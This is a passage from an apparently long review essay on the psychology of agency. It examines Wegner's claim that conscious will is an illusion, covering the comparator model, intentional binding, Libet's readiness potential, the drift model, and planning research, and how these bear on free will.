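The helping-hands participants sent no command to the arms in the mirror, so the comparator model can't explain why hearing the right instructions raised their ratings of control. Mismatches also don't always weaken the feeling of control. Frith describes people who steered a cursor while the screen gave misleading information about their hand. They corrected for this, but didn't notice they were doing so until the deviation reached about 15 degrees. After some kinds of brain damage, patients insist that they can move a paralysed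 arm and have just done so. Frith thinks they form the intention to move but never register that the arm stayed still. Their intention seems to be enough to make them feel they have acted, which is closer to Wegner's view.

Moore deals with some such cases by separating the *feeling* of agency, a background sense of control, from the *judgement* of agency, a conclusion about who did something. If you press a key alone in a room and something unexpected happens, the result may not feel like yours, but you will probably conclude that you caused it. The comparator model is meant to explain the feeling, whereas Wegner's experiments mostly measured the judgement.

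The model is also better supported for bodily movements than for events outside the body. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) says there is evidence that a comparator contributes to the feeling of moving one's own body, but doubts that copies of motor commands also yield predictions about external events, such as a light coming on.

Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tested the comparator model on such an event. Sixteen people in each of two experiments flicked a pen across a tablet to send an invisible cursor to a target, with a cloak hiding their arms. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but on some trials the researchers showed the wrong colour. Participants then rated how much control they had had over the colour. According to the model, people should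 feel more control over red than green after a bad shot, because the movement should have led the brain to predict red. Instead, ratings were high after green and low after red, and where the cursor had gone made little or no difference.

Schreiner and colleagues concluded that people compare the result with their goal and don't need the prediction. But their participants missed on about 70 per cent of trials, so the predictions may have been poor. The researchers replied that in that case larger misses should have lowered the ratings, but they didn't. They conceded that people may take credit for good results, which would produce the same pattern.

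### Intentional binding

Ratings can't easily distinguish a feeling of control from a guess, so researchers wanted a measure that didn't involve asking people about control. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) used people's sense of time, which they measured with a clock method pioneered by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. In other blocks, they reported when they had heard a tone. Sometimes the press or the tone came alone, and sometimes the tone followed the press by 250 milliseconds. The researchers then calculated how much the perceived time of each event shifted when the two were paired.

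They also used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make the participants' hands twitch. In a control condition, they stimulated a different area, which produced a click from the equipment but no movement.

| What came before the tone | Shift in its judged time | Shift in the tone's judged time | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
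| Forced twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

A voluntary action and its effect thus seemed closer together than they were, which Haggard and colleagues named *intentional binding*. After a forced twitch, the two events seemed farther apart than they were. The difference between the conditions was significant (p = .022), but the group of nine people was very small. In a second experiment, with 12 students, the tone seemed 97 milliseconds early when it always came 250 milliseconds after the press, but only 11 milliseconds early when it always came 650 milliseconds after. The effect weakened further when the delays were mixed unpredictably.

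Besides lacking an intention, the forced twitch is a surprise, as Haggard and colleagues noted, and people are bad at timing it. Participants judged a twitch on its own to have happened 83 milliseconds later than it did, compared with 6 for a key press. This matters because *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) offers an alternative explanation, in which people expect a certain gap between any cause and its effect, and their judgements drift towards that gap. Based on the times people gave for each event alone, the gap should have seemed about 259 milliseconds long after a key press and 182 after a twitch. When the events came together, the key-press gap shrank to 198 and the twitch gap grew to 240. A drift towards one expected gap explains why they moved in opposite directions, without reference to intention. It doesn't explain why the key-press gap ended up shorter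 than the twitch gap, though with so few people that may be noise.

### Agency or causation

Researchers have used binding as a stand-in for the sense of agency in many later experiments, including some on whether doubting free will weakens that sense. This is justified only if binding depends on acting, not just on seeing that one event causes another.

Marc Buehner argued for the second view in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012). The Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time* describes his experiments, in which people had to predict when a light would flash. They expected the flash earlier when a button press caused it than when another light merely came first, and the difference was about the same whether they or a machine pressed the button. Buehner reasoned that people know causes and effects tend to be close in time, so when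 they are unsure of an interval, knowing that one event caused the other makes it seem shorter.

Suzuki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in virtual reality. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), they reported equal binding whether people pressed a virtual button or only watched a virtual hand press it, though people felt more agency when they pressed it themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this in three experiments with 26 people each. In the experiment closest to the original, participants judged the interval before a tone to be 378 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 410 when they watched the hand, and 411 when the button moved by itself. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that less accurate hand-tracking had affected the earlier result but couldn't test this.

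In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, however, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) reanalysed their own experiment, in which a key press switched on a virtual light bulb. Binding was as strong when the experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the key as when the participant pressed it, and both produced more binding than an event on the screen. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020) suggests a middle position. Delays seemed shorter when an experimenter caused the effect than when two events were unrelated, and shorter still when participants caused it themselves. Acting may therefore add to the binding that causation produces on its own.

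Even so, binding is an unreliable guide to how much agency someone feels. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), people who worked in pairs showed more binding if they reported more agency, but people paired with a computer did not. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports less binding as people learn a task, although better performance usually goes with a stronger reported sense of agency. Wiesing and Zimmermann also cite evidence that results from the clock method don't correlate with people's direct estimates of the interval, as they should if both measure the same feeling.

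### Wegner's group and the timing of tones

Wegner took Haggard's approach in *Modulating the sense of agency with external cues* (Moore, Wegner and Haggard, 2009). Before each movement, the 25 participants heard a high or low tone, which was meant to make them think of a possible result. They then either pressed a key or let an experimenter or a motor pull their finger down onto it. One of the same two tones followed, and they estimated the time between the movement and that tone.

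Intervals seemed shorter after voluntary presses. They also seemed shorter when the earlier tone matched the later one, and this effect was larger when someone or something else had moved the finger. A second experiment tested 24 people using only passive movements. A matching tone made the interval seem shorter if it came one second before the movement, but not ten seconds before.

This fits Wegner's priority condition, and participants didn't have to answer a question about control. But hearing the same tone twice in a few seconds might make the second easier to register, and so make it seem earlier. That effect would also fade over ten seconds. *Me or not me* (2009), a commentary on the experiments, presents them as an attempt to show that outside cues can outweigh or even replace signals from the motor system. The experiments don't show this, because nobody established that participants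 felt they had pressed the key when the motor pressed it.

In *Time warp*, Ebert and Wegner (2009) compared people's estimates of a delay with their ratings of how much they felt they had caused a movement. People pushed or pulled a joystick while looking at a picture of an object such as an apple, which then moved away or came closer. Half the time it moved in the same direction as the joystick. In the first experiment, 22 people judged the delay between the two movements to be 413 milliseconds on average when the directions matched and 452 when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the feeling of having moved the object was 4.10 when the directions matched and 3.35 when they didn't. People whose ratings differed more between the two conditions also tended to show a larger difference in judged delay (r = .45).

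But these participants had answered both questions on every trial, so one answer may have influenced the other. When Ebert and Wegner asked 47 people the questions in separate blocks, a match still raised the ratings (4.77 against 3.01) and slightly shortened the judged delay (422 against 435 milliseconds), but the two effects were no longer correlated (r = −.05). Ebert and Wegner concluded that binding and ratings may measure different aspects of authorship, but it is just as possible that binding does not measure authorship at all.

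### Weighing the cues

Moore and colleagues explained their result by *cue integration*, the idea that the brain combines several kinds of evidence about who did something, including motor signals, earlier thoughts and the surrounding situation, and weighs each by its reliability. Wegner's later idea of authorship processing already allowed for several kinds of evidence, and cue integration adds a rule for combining them.

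In the simplest version, a cue's reliability is 1 divided by the square of its typical error, and its weight is its share of the total reliability. The following numbers are invented. Suppose signals from your arm put the chance that you pressed a switch at 90 out of 100, with a typical error of 10, while the situation puts it at 40, with a typical error of 20. The reliabilities are 1/100 and 1/400, so the arm gets a weight of 0.8 and the situation 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. Now suppose that a well-timed thought of the light raises the estimate from the situation to 70:

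| Signals from the arm (invented) | Their weight | Estimate without the thought | Estimate with the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (typical error 10) | 0.8 | 80 | 86 |
| Noisy (typical error 40) | 0.2 | 50 | 74 |

The same thought adds 6 points when the arm's signals are clear and 24 when they are noisy. Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the earlier tone made more difference when the finger moved passively.

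Moore describes further support from research on binding and schizophrenia. In one experiment, when a key press usually produced a tone, binding occurred even on trials without the tone, so a strong prediction was enough. When the tone was less likely, binding occurred only if the tone came. People with schizophrenia, whose motor predictions seem to be unreliable, relied more than others on what they saw when judging their own movements.

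Recent reviews favour this kind of compromise. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (2026) presents cue integration as a way to combine the comparator model with Wegner's theory. According to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, the comparator model applies to the immediate experience of moving, and Wegner's theory applies to later judgements based on context and belief.

Under this compromise, experimenters can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that one cue must have had more weight, because they rarely measure the reliability of each cue separately. Schreiner and colleagues complained that this makes the comparator part of the theory very hard to refute, since defenders can always say that the comparator's weight had dropped to zero.

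### When choosing is easy

Both the comparator and Wegner's account leave out how easily a person chooses an action before moving. When the hidden arrow in Wenke and colleagues' experiment matched the visible one, people chose a key more easily and felt more control over the colour that followed. Neither theory explains this, because the hidden arrow didn't help people predict the colour and they weren't aware of the arrow.

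People's feeling of control does not seem to come simply from noticing that they responded quickly. Valérian Chambon and Patrick Haggard tested this explanation by lengthening the time between the hidden arrow and the visible one, which reverses the usual effect, so that a matching arrow slows people down. *From action intentions to action effects* reports that participants still felt more control after matching arrows, although they were slower and made more errors. Brain scans also supported this conclusion. When the arrows conflicted, activity in the angular gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe, was related to the loss of felt control at the moment of choosing, before the colour appeared.

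The extra control people felt was an illusion, because the keys produced the colours just as reliably whichever way the hidden arrow pointed. But ease of choosing is usually a good sign of control, since people who know at once which switch to press generally also know what it will do.

### A better-informed feeling

Knoblich and Repp (2009) called Wegner's account "a bit pessimistic" about whether the brain has accurate information on what a person has caused. Haggard (2005), in *Conscious intention and motor cognition*, argued that intention and agency come from the processes that prepare and predict movement, "not merely from retrospective inference". The evidence supports both papers insofar as people who move voluntarily have signals that an onlooker lacks, and outside cues seem to influence them less.

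This limits what Wegner's illusions can tell us about ordinary life. In the helping-hands studies there was no command to move, in I Spy someone else's hand was also on the board, and in the flashing-tile experiments participants could not tell from the key press whose square had stopped. Wegner had good reason to choose situations where the best evidence was missing or useless, because errors are easiest to find there. But a high error rate in those conditions is weak evidence of how often people are wrong about everyday actions, such as reaching for a light switch.

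Even with these signals, the feeling of agency can still be wrong, as the hidden arrows show, and it is still indirect. Like Wegner, Frith, who did much to develop the comparator model, describes the experience of agency as the product of unconscious inference, in his case from expectations and the sensations of moving. He and Wegner disagree mainly about which evidence the inference uses.

More importantly for Wegner's thesis, a match between predicted and sensed movement would show at most that your own motor system sent the command, not what led it to do so. If you reached for the hall light out of habit, the movement would match the prediction just as well as if a conscious thought had caused it. You would be right to feel that you had turned on the light, but you would have no direct evidence that your conscious thought had made you do it.

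## Whether a mistaken feeling shows that conscious thought does nothing

Wegner's critics mostly objected to what he concluded from the mistakes people make about their own actions. His writings contain three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately:

- The feeling of will can be wrong.
- The feeling is never a direct reading of what caused an action, even when it is right.
- Conscious thoughts do not cause actions.

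Few people dispute that the feeling of willing an action can be mistaken, and the experiments on mirrors, primes and finger-reading give reasonable support for this. People disagree about how much such mistakes tell us about whether conscious thought affects what we do.

### Three readings of the book's title

In *When consciousness matters*, a review of *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, Nahmias (2002) considered three things the book's title might mean. One is that no immaterial mind moves the body. Nahmias doubted that this was Wegner's point, because most psychologists and philosophers already believe it and evidence about pendulums and Ouija boards has little bearing on it. Another possible meaning is that conscious experience has no effects at all. That doesn't fit the book either, because Wegner wrote that the feeling of will "need not be a mere epiphenomenon" and thought it helped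 people remember their actions and judge themselves morally.

Nahmias settled on a narrower reading, which he called *modular epiphenomenalism*. On this view, one brain system produces an action, while a separate system produces both the conscious intention that comes just before the action and the feeling of having willed it. The intention does not influence that action, though the feeling may affect later ones. This is a claim about connections and timing in the brain, so neuroscientists could in principle test it. It also matches Wegner and Wheatley's diagram, which has no arrow for real causation from the thought to the action.

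It is hard to say whether Wegner believed that conscious thought does nothing. He wrote in his book that the "real causal mechanisms underlying behavior are never present in consciousness". But in a 2004 reply to his critics, he asked whether thought could still cause action if the feeling of will was not authentic, and answered, "Of course it can." Near the end of the book he called our sense of being conscious agents "technically wrong all the time", but about fifteen pages earlier he had said that experiences of will often match the real connection between thought and action.

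Some of these statements are compatible. People may be unaware of *how* a thought leads to a movement even if it does, just as they can't say how they recalled their mother's maiden name. But Wegner's statement that the real causes of action are unconscious leaves no room for conscious ones. He may have reasoned that if an unconscious process produces a thought, that process is the real cause of whatever follows. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that nearly every cause has earlier causes. A conscious decision can be a cause even if it comes in the middle of a long chain.

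### Whether exceptions disprove the rule

In the same reply, Wegner explained why he thought occasional errors were so damaging. If the earth briefly orbited a Wal-Mart store in Duluth one Wednesday, he wrote, that would refute the theory that it orbits the sun, because exceptions invalidate rules. He argued that if the feeling of will came from the cause of the action, it too ought to be perfect. Since it fails in hypnosis and automatisms, he concluded that it "is never correct".

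Wegner can't have meant literally that conscious will is an illusion, because he went on to say that authorship processing, by which people judge whether they caused an action, is right much of the time. His argument makes more sense as an attempt to show that the feeling of willing an action is never a direct perception of what caused it.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger agreed that the feeling of will and the action can each occur without the other, and that the brain activity behind them probably overlaps only loosely. But he argued that it does not follow that the activity behind the feeling never helps control the action, especially in healthy people under normal conditions. He suggested that in those conditions the feeling might even be a form of self-knowledge.

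George Ainslie compared the feeling of conscious will with vision. We misjudge where an object under water is, but we still say that we see it. The moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky, but we don't conclude that the moon is an illusion. Nahmias made a similar point about causes. A hologram can make someone seem to see an orange, but real oranges are still the usual cause of that experience.

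If a direct reading is one that can't be wrong, a single error shows that people don't have one. But Nahmias doubted that people feel infallible about their actions, since they have learned from friends, Freud and novels that they sometimes misjudge why they acted. If a direct reading is instead one that the cause produces, errors are very weak evidence that people lack one. For example, a float in the tank moves the needle of a car's fuel gauge, even though the needle sometimes sticks.

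Wegner argues that a mind with both authentic and illusory feelings of will would need extra systems. The fuel gauge suggests a flaw in this argument, because a gauge can give a wrong reading without any extra parts, and so can the authorship processing Wegner himself describes. His argument counts against a theory that combines an infallible inner sense with a separate source of errors, but not against one based on a single motor system signal that is usually right, which is roughly what the comparator model describes.

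Hume's argument and Nisbett and Wilson's research give better reasons to think that people lack direct knowledge of what causes their actions. Even Anthony Jack and Philip Robbins, who thought Wegner's thesis was holding psychology back, said he was "absolutely right" that we have no direct access to the causes of our actions.

The comparison with vision is also limited, because we can check what we see with a ruler and know that our eyes are usually accurate. Nobody has a comparable measure of how often the thought that seems to cause an everyday action really does cause it. Nahmias argued that experiences of will are probably accurate in general because they help us act effectively. But the feeling could help if it were a reliable sign that we had done something, even if it were a poor guide to whether a conscious thought had made us do it.

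Hohwy (2004), in *The Experience of Mental Causation*, also compared the feeling with vision, but was less reassured. He agreed that unreliable awareness of mental causes doesn't show that there are none. But he thought people want more than for their beliefs and desires to cause their movements. They also want to be aware of this when it happens, to have some control over which reasons they act on, and to judge correctly when their thoughts cause their actions. Hohwy imagined a world in which everyone has delusions of control, as some people with schizophrenia do. Intentions would still cause movements, and people could still predict one another's behaviour, but each person would feel that someone else was producing their actions. He doubted that anyone there would care much about defending mental causation. If he is right, errors in the feeling of will matter even if conscious thoughts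 do cause actions.

### The quarrel over the word "illusion"

Wegner had considered other titles for *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, including *The Construction of Conscious Will*, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had warned him that "illusion" was a provocative word. Several critics accepted much of what he said about the feeling of conscious will but thought he had described it wrongly.

Jack and Robbins argued that a genuine illusion persists after you learn the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line still looks longer after you have measured both. They thought someone who reads Hume or Wegner can give up the belief that we have direct access to the causes of our actions, so they called that belief a mistaken theory rather than an illusion.

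Nahmias added that an experience is illusory only if it presents something as having a feature which that thing lacks, whereas an experience that leaves something out is incomplete. When one billiard ball strikes another, we don't see what their molecules are doing, but our impression that the first ball moved the second is not an illusion. Likewise, people don't feel the nerve signals between deciding to raise an arm and raising it. If Wegner meant only that such mechanisms are hidden from us, "incomplete" would have been a better word than "illusory."

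The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn came closer to what Wegner seems to have meant. He thought the experience of will was real but wrongly seemed to *explain* the action. His example was mental imagery. People take longer to report the details of something they imagine as small, and they feel that this is because the details are harder to see. Pylyshyn thought the real reason was that people know small things are harder to see, and make their imagining conform to what they know. Even if they experience the events in the correct order, they are mistaken about why they take longer.

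This version might pass Jack and Robbins's test, since Wegner held that no argument or research could dispel the feeling of will. But only the feeling of acting may persist. A physicalist, who believes that the mind is entirely physical, still feels that she acts on purpose, but doesn't feel that an immaterial soul is at work. Researchers would need careful descriptions of what acting feels like to decide whether people also ordinarily seem to observe the causes of their actions directly. Nahmias complained that neither Wegner nor anyone else had adequately collected such descriptions.

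### Evidence that actions bypass conscious thought

If conscious thoughts do nothing, actions must *bypass* them, meaning that the thoughts make no difference to what people do. Nahmias argued that Wegner's unusual cases can't establish this, because each has a particular feature that explains why the feeling of will didn't match the action. The right evidence would have to come from the brain and show that the processes behind conscious intentions have no regular influence on the processes that produce voluntary movement.

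Wegner did cite some brain research. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed brains of conscious patients and made parts of their bodies move. The patients told him, "I didn't do that. You did." In a case reported by the physiologist José Delgado, however, the patient gave reasons for a movement that the stimulation had produced. Wegner concluded that the part of the brain that provides the experience of will is separate from the part that produces action.

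Joseph Bogen objected that Wegner had given Delgado's single case as much weight as Penfield's large body of data. Nahmias suggested that Delgado and Penfield might have stimulated different points along the same causal chain. A doctor who taps your knee makes your leg kick without your willing it, but this doesn't show that your intentions are disconnected from your leg. Even if separate systems produce actions and intentions, one may still influence the other.

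Wegner also proposed that automatisms might be the rule and conscious will the exception. Other psychologists had been finding automatic processes almost everywhere, and one of them, John Bargh, had put the automatic share of our moment-to-moment psychological reactions at 99.44 per cent. Zhu (2004), in *Is conscious will an illusion?*, replied that "automatic" doesn't always mean "uncontrolled", since people start typing and driving on purpose and can stop. He added that conscious control may account for a small share of mental life and still matter, because people need it to plan, correct errors, learn skills and resist temptation.

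Nahmias pointed out that automatisms might occur because something has interrupted the usual influence of conscious intentions. If so, they are a poor guide to ordinary actions. Researchers could test this by comparing brain activity during automatisms and similar intentional actions, but Wegner offered no such comparison.

### Libet's experiment

Benjamin Libet's research seemed to offer more direct evidence of bypassing. In the 1960s, scientists had discovered that a slow change in the brain's electrical activity, the *readiness potential*, precedes voluntary movements. It is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so researchers average recordings from many movements.

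In 1983, Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and to report when they first felt the urge or intention to move, using the clock method that Haggard later borrowed. The readiness potential began at least 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported intention came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing an action about a third of a second before the person is aware of intending it. He thought people could still veto the movement in the remaining time.

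Wegner inferred that the conscious intention "might just be a loose end", produced by earlier brain activity but not leading to the action. Yet he denied that his thesis depended on Libet's result, arguing that the feeling of will would still be a reconstruction of what caused the action even if it came well before the relevant brain activity. He was right that the feeling could come first and still not be a direct reading of the cause. But modular epiphenomenalism says that conscious intentions come too late to affect the action or have no route to it, and Libet's result was Wegner's main evidence that they come too late.

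Libet's experiment is weak evidence that conscious thought does nothing, even if we have no doubts about the brain signal. *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2015) pointed out that Libet told participants not to plan their movements, which left conscious thought little to do. Zhu argued that participants had already formed a conscious intention when they accepted Libet's instructions. Without that intention, they would not have been flexing their wrists.

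The reported times are also hard to interpret. When Nahmias asked people to lift a finger spontaneously, some felt that they started the movement, some felt an urge come over them, and some noticed a desire to move only afterwards. Jack and Robbins distinguished having a conscious intention from noticing it. Libet's participants could report only what they had noticed, and noticing an intention may take time.

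### What the readiness potential may be

Libet assumed that the readiness potential starts when the brain begins preparing a particular movement. In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed another explanation. Activity in the brain's motor system constantly drifts up and down. When people have agreed to move at some point but have no reason to choose one moment over another, a chance upward drift may determine when they move.

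Their model keeps track of a level of activity, *x*, and a movement begins when *x* reaches a threshold. In each short time step Δ*t*, *x* changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move sooner or later. The leak term, *kx*, pulls the activity back down, more strongly as *x* rises. The last term adds noise, where *ξ* is a random number and *c* sets the size of the fluctuations. The push alone is usually too weak to bring the activity to the threshold, so the exact moment of movement depends on the noise.

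This could produce a readiness potential even if the brain has not decided anything when the signal begins. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Because they include only stretches that ended at the threshold, the average slopes upwards. Averaging many share prices over the weeks before each reached a record high would also show a steady rise, although nobody had planned it. On this account, the decision to move happens when activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and much closer to the time people report.

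Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with clicks at random moments while they waited to move spontaneously, and asking them to respond to each click as fast as they could. If activity drifts, the fastest responses should follow clicks that arrive when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the recorded signal had already drifted in the direction of a readiness potential before the clicks that led to the fastest responses, although nobody could have known that a click was coming.

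In 2019, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and their colleagues asked whether Libet's finding applies to decisions that people care about. Participants pressed a key to choose between two charities. In some trials, their choice could send $1,000 to the charity they picked, while in others both charities would receive the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, but was absent or much weaker before the meaningful ones. Perhaps chance fluctuations settle a choice only when the person has no reason to prefer either option.

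In 2024, Maoz and Schurger, working with Jake Gavenas and Ueli Rutishauser, used computer simulations to show how the slow rise might come from networks of nerve cells. Spontaneous fluctuations in the simulated networks produced a similar rise without any outside signal to trigger it.

The drift explanation makes it unsafe to treat the start of the readiness potential as an unconscious decision. Some preparation may still take place then, since the steady push in the model could reflect it. The explanation also doesn't show that a conscious intention triggers the movement. If noise determines when someone flexes a wrist, the person may have consciously decided only to flex it at some point.

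### Intending now and intending later

Many conscious intentions concern future actions. Nahmias gave the examples of intending to go jogging that afternoon and planning how to answer a student's likely question. Even if an intention that comes immediately before a movement has no effect on it, an earlier one might. After the American footballer Tiffeny Milbrett scored a late equaliser in the 2000 Olympic final, she explained, "I had no thoughts. My body just did what it did." Nahmias considered the goal no less hers, because athletes train deliberately so that they can act without stopping to think.

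Zhu added that intentions also guide an action once it has begun. Someone writing a book has to keep returning to the intention to finish it, and that intention guides their work for months. Wegner's examples mostly involve brief movements, so they leave out this kind of influence.

Gerald Zuriff used the simpler example of a shopping list. If he consults the list before choosing a cereal, it is one of the causes of his choice. If he has memorised the list and recalls it in the shop, the recalled list is also a cause. He concluded that mental events such as remembering, planning and calculating often cause actions. Brain events connect the recalled list to the hand that picks up the box, but they don't make the list irrelevant, just as the nerve signals from his eyes don't make a paper list irrelevant.

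Wegner could accept the shopping list example, since he granted that thoughts may cause actions. But he complained that no scientific demonstration that an action needs a conscious thought was nearly as convincing as our everyday impression that it does. The shopping list doesn't show that need either. Remembered information clearly affects the choice, but a regular customer might reach for the same cereal without consciously recalling anything.

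### Experiments on planning

The philosopher Alfred Mele argued that psychologists already had better evidence in Peter Gollwitzer's research on *implementation intentions*. As Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain, an ordinary goal specifies only what someone wants to achieve, while an implementation intention also specifies when, where and how they will act, in the form "When X happens, I will do Y."

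In one experiment that Mele discussed, people going through drug withdrawal took on the goal of writing a short CV by five o'clock that afternoon. Some also planned when and where they would write it, while the others planned when and where they would eat lunch. Of those who planned the writing, 80 per cent finished the CV, compared with none of the others.

Most effects are less dramatic. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which found that people with a plan did 0.65 standard deviations better on average than people without one (*d* = 0.65). If the results in both groups follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74 per cent of the people without a plan. A more recent meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66 for various thoughts, feelings and actions. The effects were larger when people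 used the "if-then" form, were highly motivated and rehearsed their plans.

Joachim Krueger, a psychologist who commented on Wegner's book, doubted that researchers could ever manipulate conscious will, because participants have to supply the intention themselves. The planning studies partly avoid this problem, because the researchers decide which participants to instruct to plan, and those participants act differently. Mele concluded that conscious intentions, or the brain states that correspond to them, are among the causes of what people do. These experiments are much better evidence about the causes of action than a feeling of will is, because they compare what people do with and without the plan.

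### Whether the plan has to be conscious

Someone sympathetic to Wegner could reply that the plan works because it changes the brain, and that being conscious of it adds nothing. Some research on planning seems to support this. According to *More than planned* (2018), once people have formed an if-then plan, the right situation starts the planned response automatically. They respond quickly, even when their minds are busy, and need no further conscious intention, though they may have made the plan consciously.

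Mathieson draws a different conclusion in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, arguing that a plan is more likely to succeed if the intention is *access conscious*, meaning that the person can reason with it, talk about it and use it to guide their actions. This is plausible, since people have to understand a plan before they can rehearse it or fit it around the rest of their day. But most planning studies compare people who consciously made a plan with people who didn't make that plan. To show that consciousness matters, researchers would also need to test people who have the same plan but aren't conscious of it.

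Researchers could test whether being conscious of a plan helps people to act on it. One group would learn in words to press a key whenever the number seven appears, and another would acquire the same link from stimuli shown too briefly to see. The researchers would have to check that nobody in the second group was aware of the link, and that seeing a seven speeded the key press equally in both groups. They could then change the task, for instance by disabling the key or replacing the number with the word "seven". If both groups coped equally well, being conscious of the plan would seem to add nothing. If the group that knew the plan adapted better, that would be evidence that conscious access to an intention helps to control action.

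The hard part would be giving people a plan without their knowing it. Priming experiments have struggled to show that unseen words affect a judgement, and a plan is more complicated to convey. If the researchers couldn't make the unconscious link as strong as the conscious one, any difference between the groups might come from the strength of the link rather than from whether it was conscious.

Even a successful experiment could not show whether the conscious experience or the accompanying brain activity produced the result. The groups would differ in both, because nobody can change a person's experience while leaving the brain exactly as it was. This is not a problem for those who think a conscious intention is a kind of brain activity. Nahmias compared intentions to genes, which have effects even though they consist of DNA molecules. An epiphenomenalist such as Huxley could accept every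 result of the planning studies and attribute them all to the brain activity. Evidence that the feeling of will is sometimes mistaken cannot settle this disagreement about how experience is related to the brain.

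## Whether the findings undermine free will and responsibility

Scientists who call free will an illusion usually rely on a short argument, which Nahmias outlines in *Is Free Will an Illusion?*: free will requires that X is not the case, research shows that X is the case, so people lack free will. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what X is. X could be that our choices have causes, that our reasons don't guide what we do, or that our conscious thoughts don't control what we do. Wegner's findings bear very differently on these three claims, and he thought the usual debate about free will was misconceived.

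### Wegner's answer and the "Free Willer"

Wegner described the debate as a quarrel nobody could win, in which believers in free will see determinists as "robogeeks" who want to be automatons, and determinists see believers as bad scientists who can't fit human beings into the universe. Determinists present evidence that behaviour follows from mechanisms, and believers reply that they know from experience that they choose. Wegner argued that free will is a feeling and determinism is a process, so the two don't compete. Choosing between them made no more sense to him than asking whether to dance or to move about the room in time with the music. He thought psychologists could accept both by explaining how the process produces the feeling.

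To show what happens when people treat free will as a process, Wegner imagined installing a small unit called the Free Willer in a person's mind to make free choices. If it bases them on memories, habits or inherited tendencies, those things determine the choices, and the unit only adds more determinism. Its choices must therefore be independent of every past influence, which makes them random. Wegner agreed with Daniel Dennett that nobody would want a coin-flipper between their senses and their behaviour. He also thought the unit would not make anyone feel free, because people feel free when their actions follow their wishes, and random choices would not depend on those wishes.

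This is a good argument against one idea of free will, but it doesn't rely on Wegner's experiments, and it doesn't show that free will is only a feeling. Wegner quoted Voltaire's definition of liberty as "the power to do what one will", but a prisoner in a locked cell lacks some of that power, however free he feels. A compatibilist could also say that the rejected design, which chooses based on memories and attitudes, is much closer to a free person than the coin-flipper.

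Nahmias called Wegner's answer "no solution at all". He argued that people want both to feel in control and to act on their reasons, rather than act first and make up the reasons later.

### A chooser that nothing causes

Some people think a free choice has to begin with a self or soul that nothing else causes to choose. Such a self might start a movement and still be wrong about what it had started, so errors in the feeling of will do not threaten this view. Wegner's claim that the real causes of action are unconscious would threaten it if true, because a conscious self would then not cause actions.

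The main objections to a non-physical chooser are much older than Wegner's work. Since Descartes, philosophers have asked how something non-physical could move a physical body. Nahmias thinks findings about where and when brain activity occurs add little to that problem.

He also denies that psychologists and neuroscientists have shown that determinism is true. In the strict philosophical sense, determinism applies only to closed systems, and people are not closed systems because outside events keep affecting them. An experiment may show that a brain event makes a movement more likely without showing that the movement had to follow.

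Most philosophers think people could have free will even if determinism were true. In a survey of almost 1,000 philosophy faculty that Nahmias cites, 59 per cent were compatibilists. Another 14 per cent believed in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, and 12 per cent thought nobody has free will.

### Acting for one's own reasons

If acting freely means responding to one's own reasons, as many compatibilists think, it may not matter much whether a conscious thought comes late. In *Yes, We Have Conscious Will*, Sharlow imagines drinking a glass of water and then explaining that he drank it for his health, although that thought came to him only afterwards. Wegner called many such explanations confabulations, or stories the mind makes up. Sharlow points out that the story could still be true. If he has worried about his health for years, his brain may have correctly inferred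 why he drank, much as someone who sees broken glass and tyre marks in the street infers that there has been a crash.

Wegner's theory of the feeling of will therefore leaves this kind of freedom mostly untouched. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment is more of a problem, because a pair's position on a table is not a reason to prefer it. Shepherd likewise thinks Wegner's evidence poses no real threat to free will, but that research on unnoticed influences is harder to dismiss. In one experiment he describes, participants alone in a room heard what they took to be another student having a seizure and choking. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85 per cent got up to help before the recording ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed five others could hear.

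The presence of other people can be a reason not to help, since one of them may already be helping. But few of us think that our decision to save a choking stranger depends on how many people are nearby. If influences like this are common, people act on their considered reasons less often than they think. That would be true even if their feelings of will were perfectly accurate, so this threat is separate from Wegner's.

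### Conscious control

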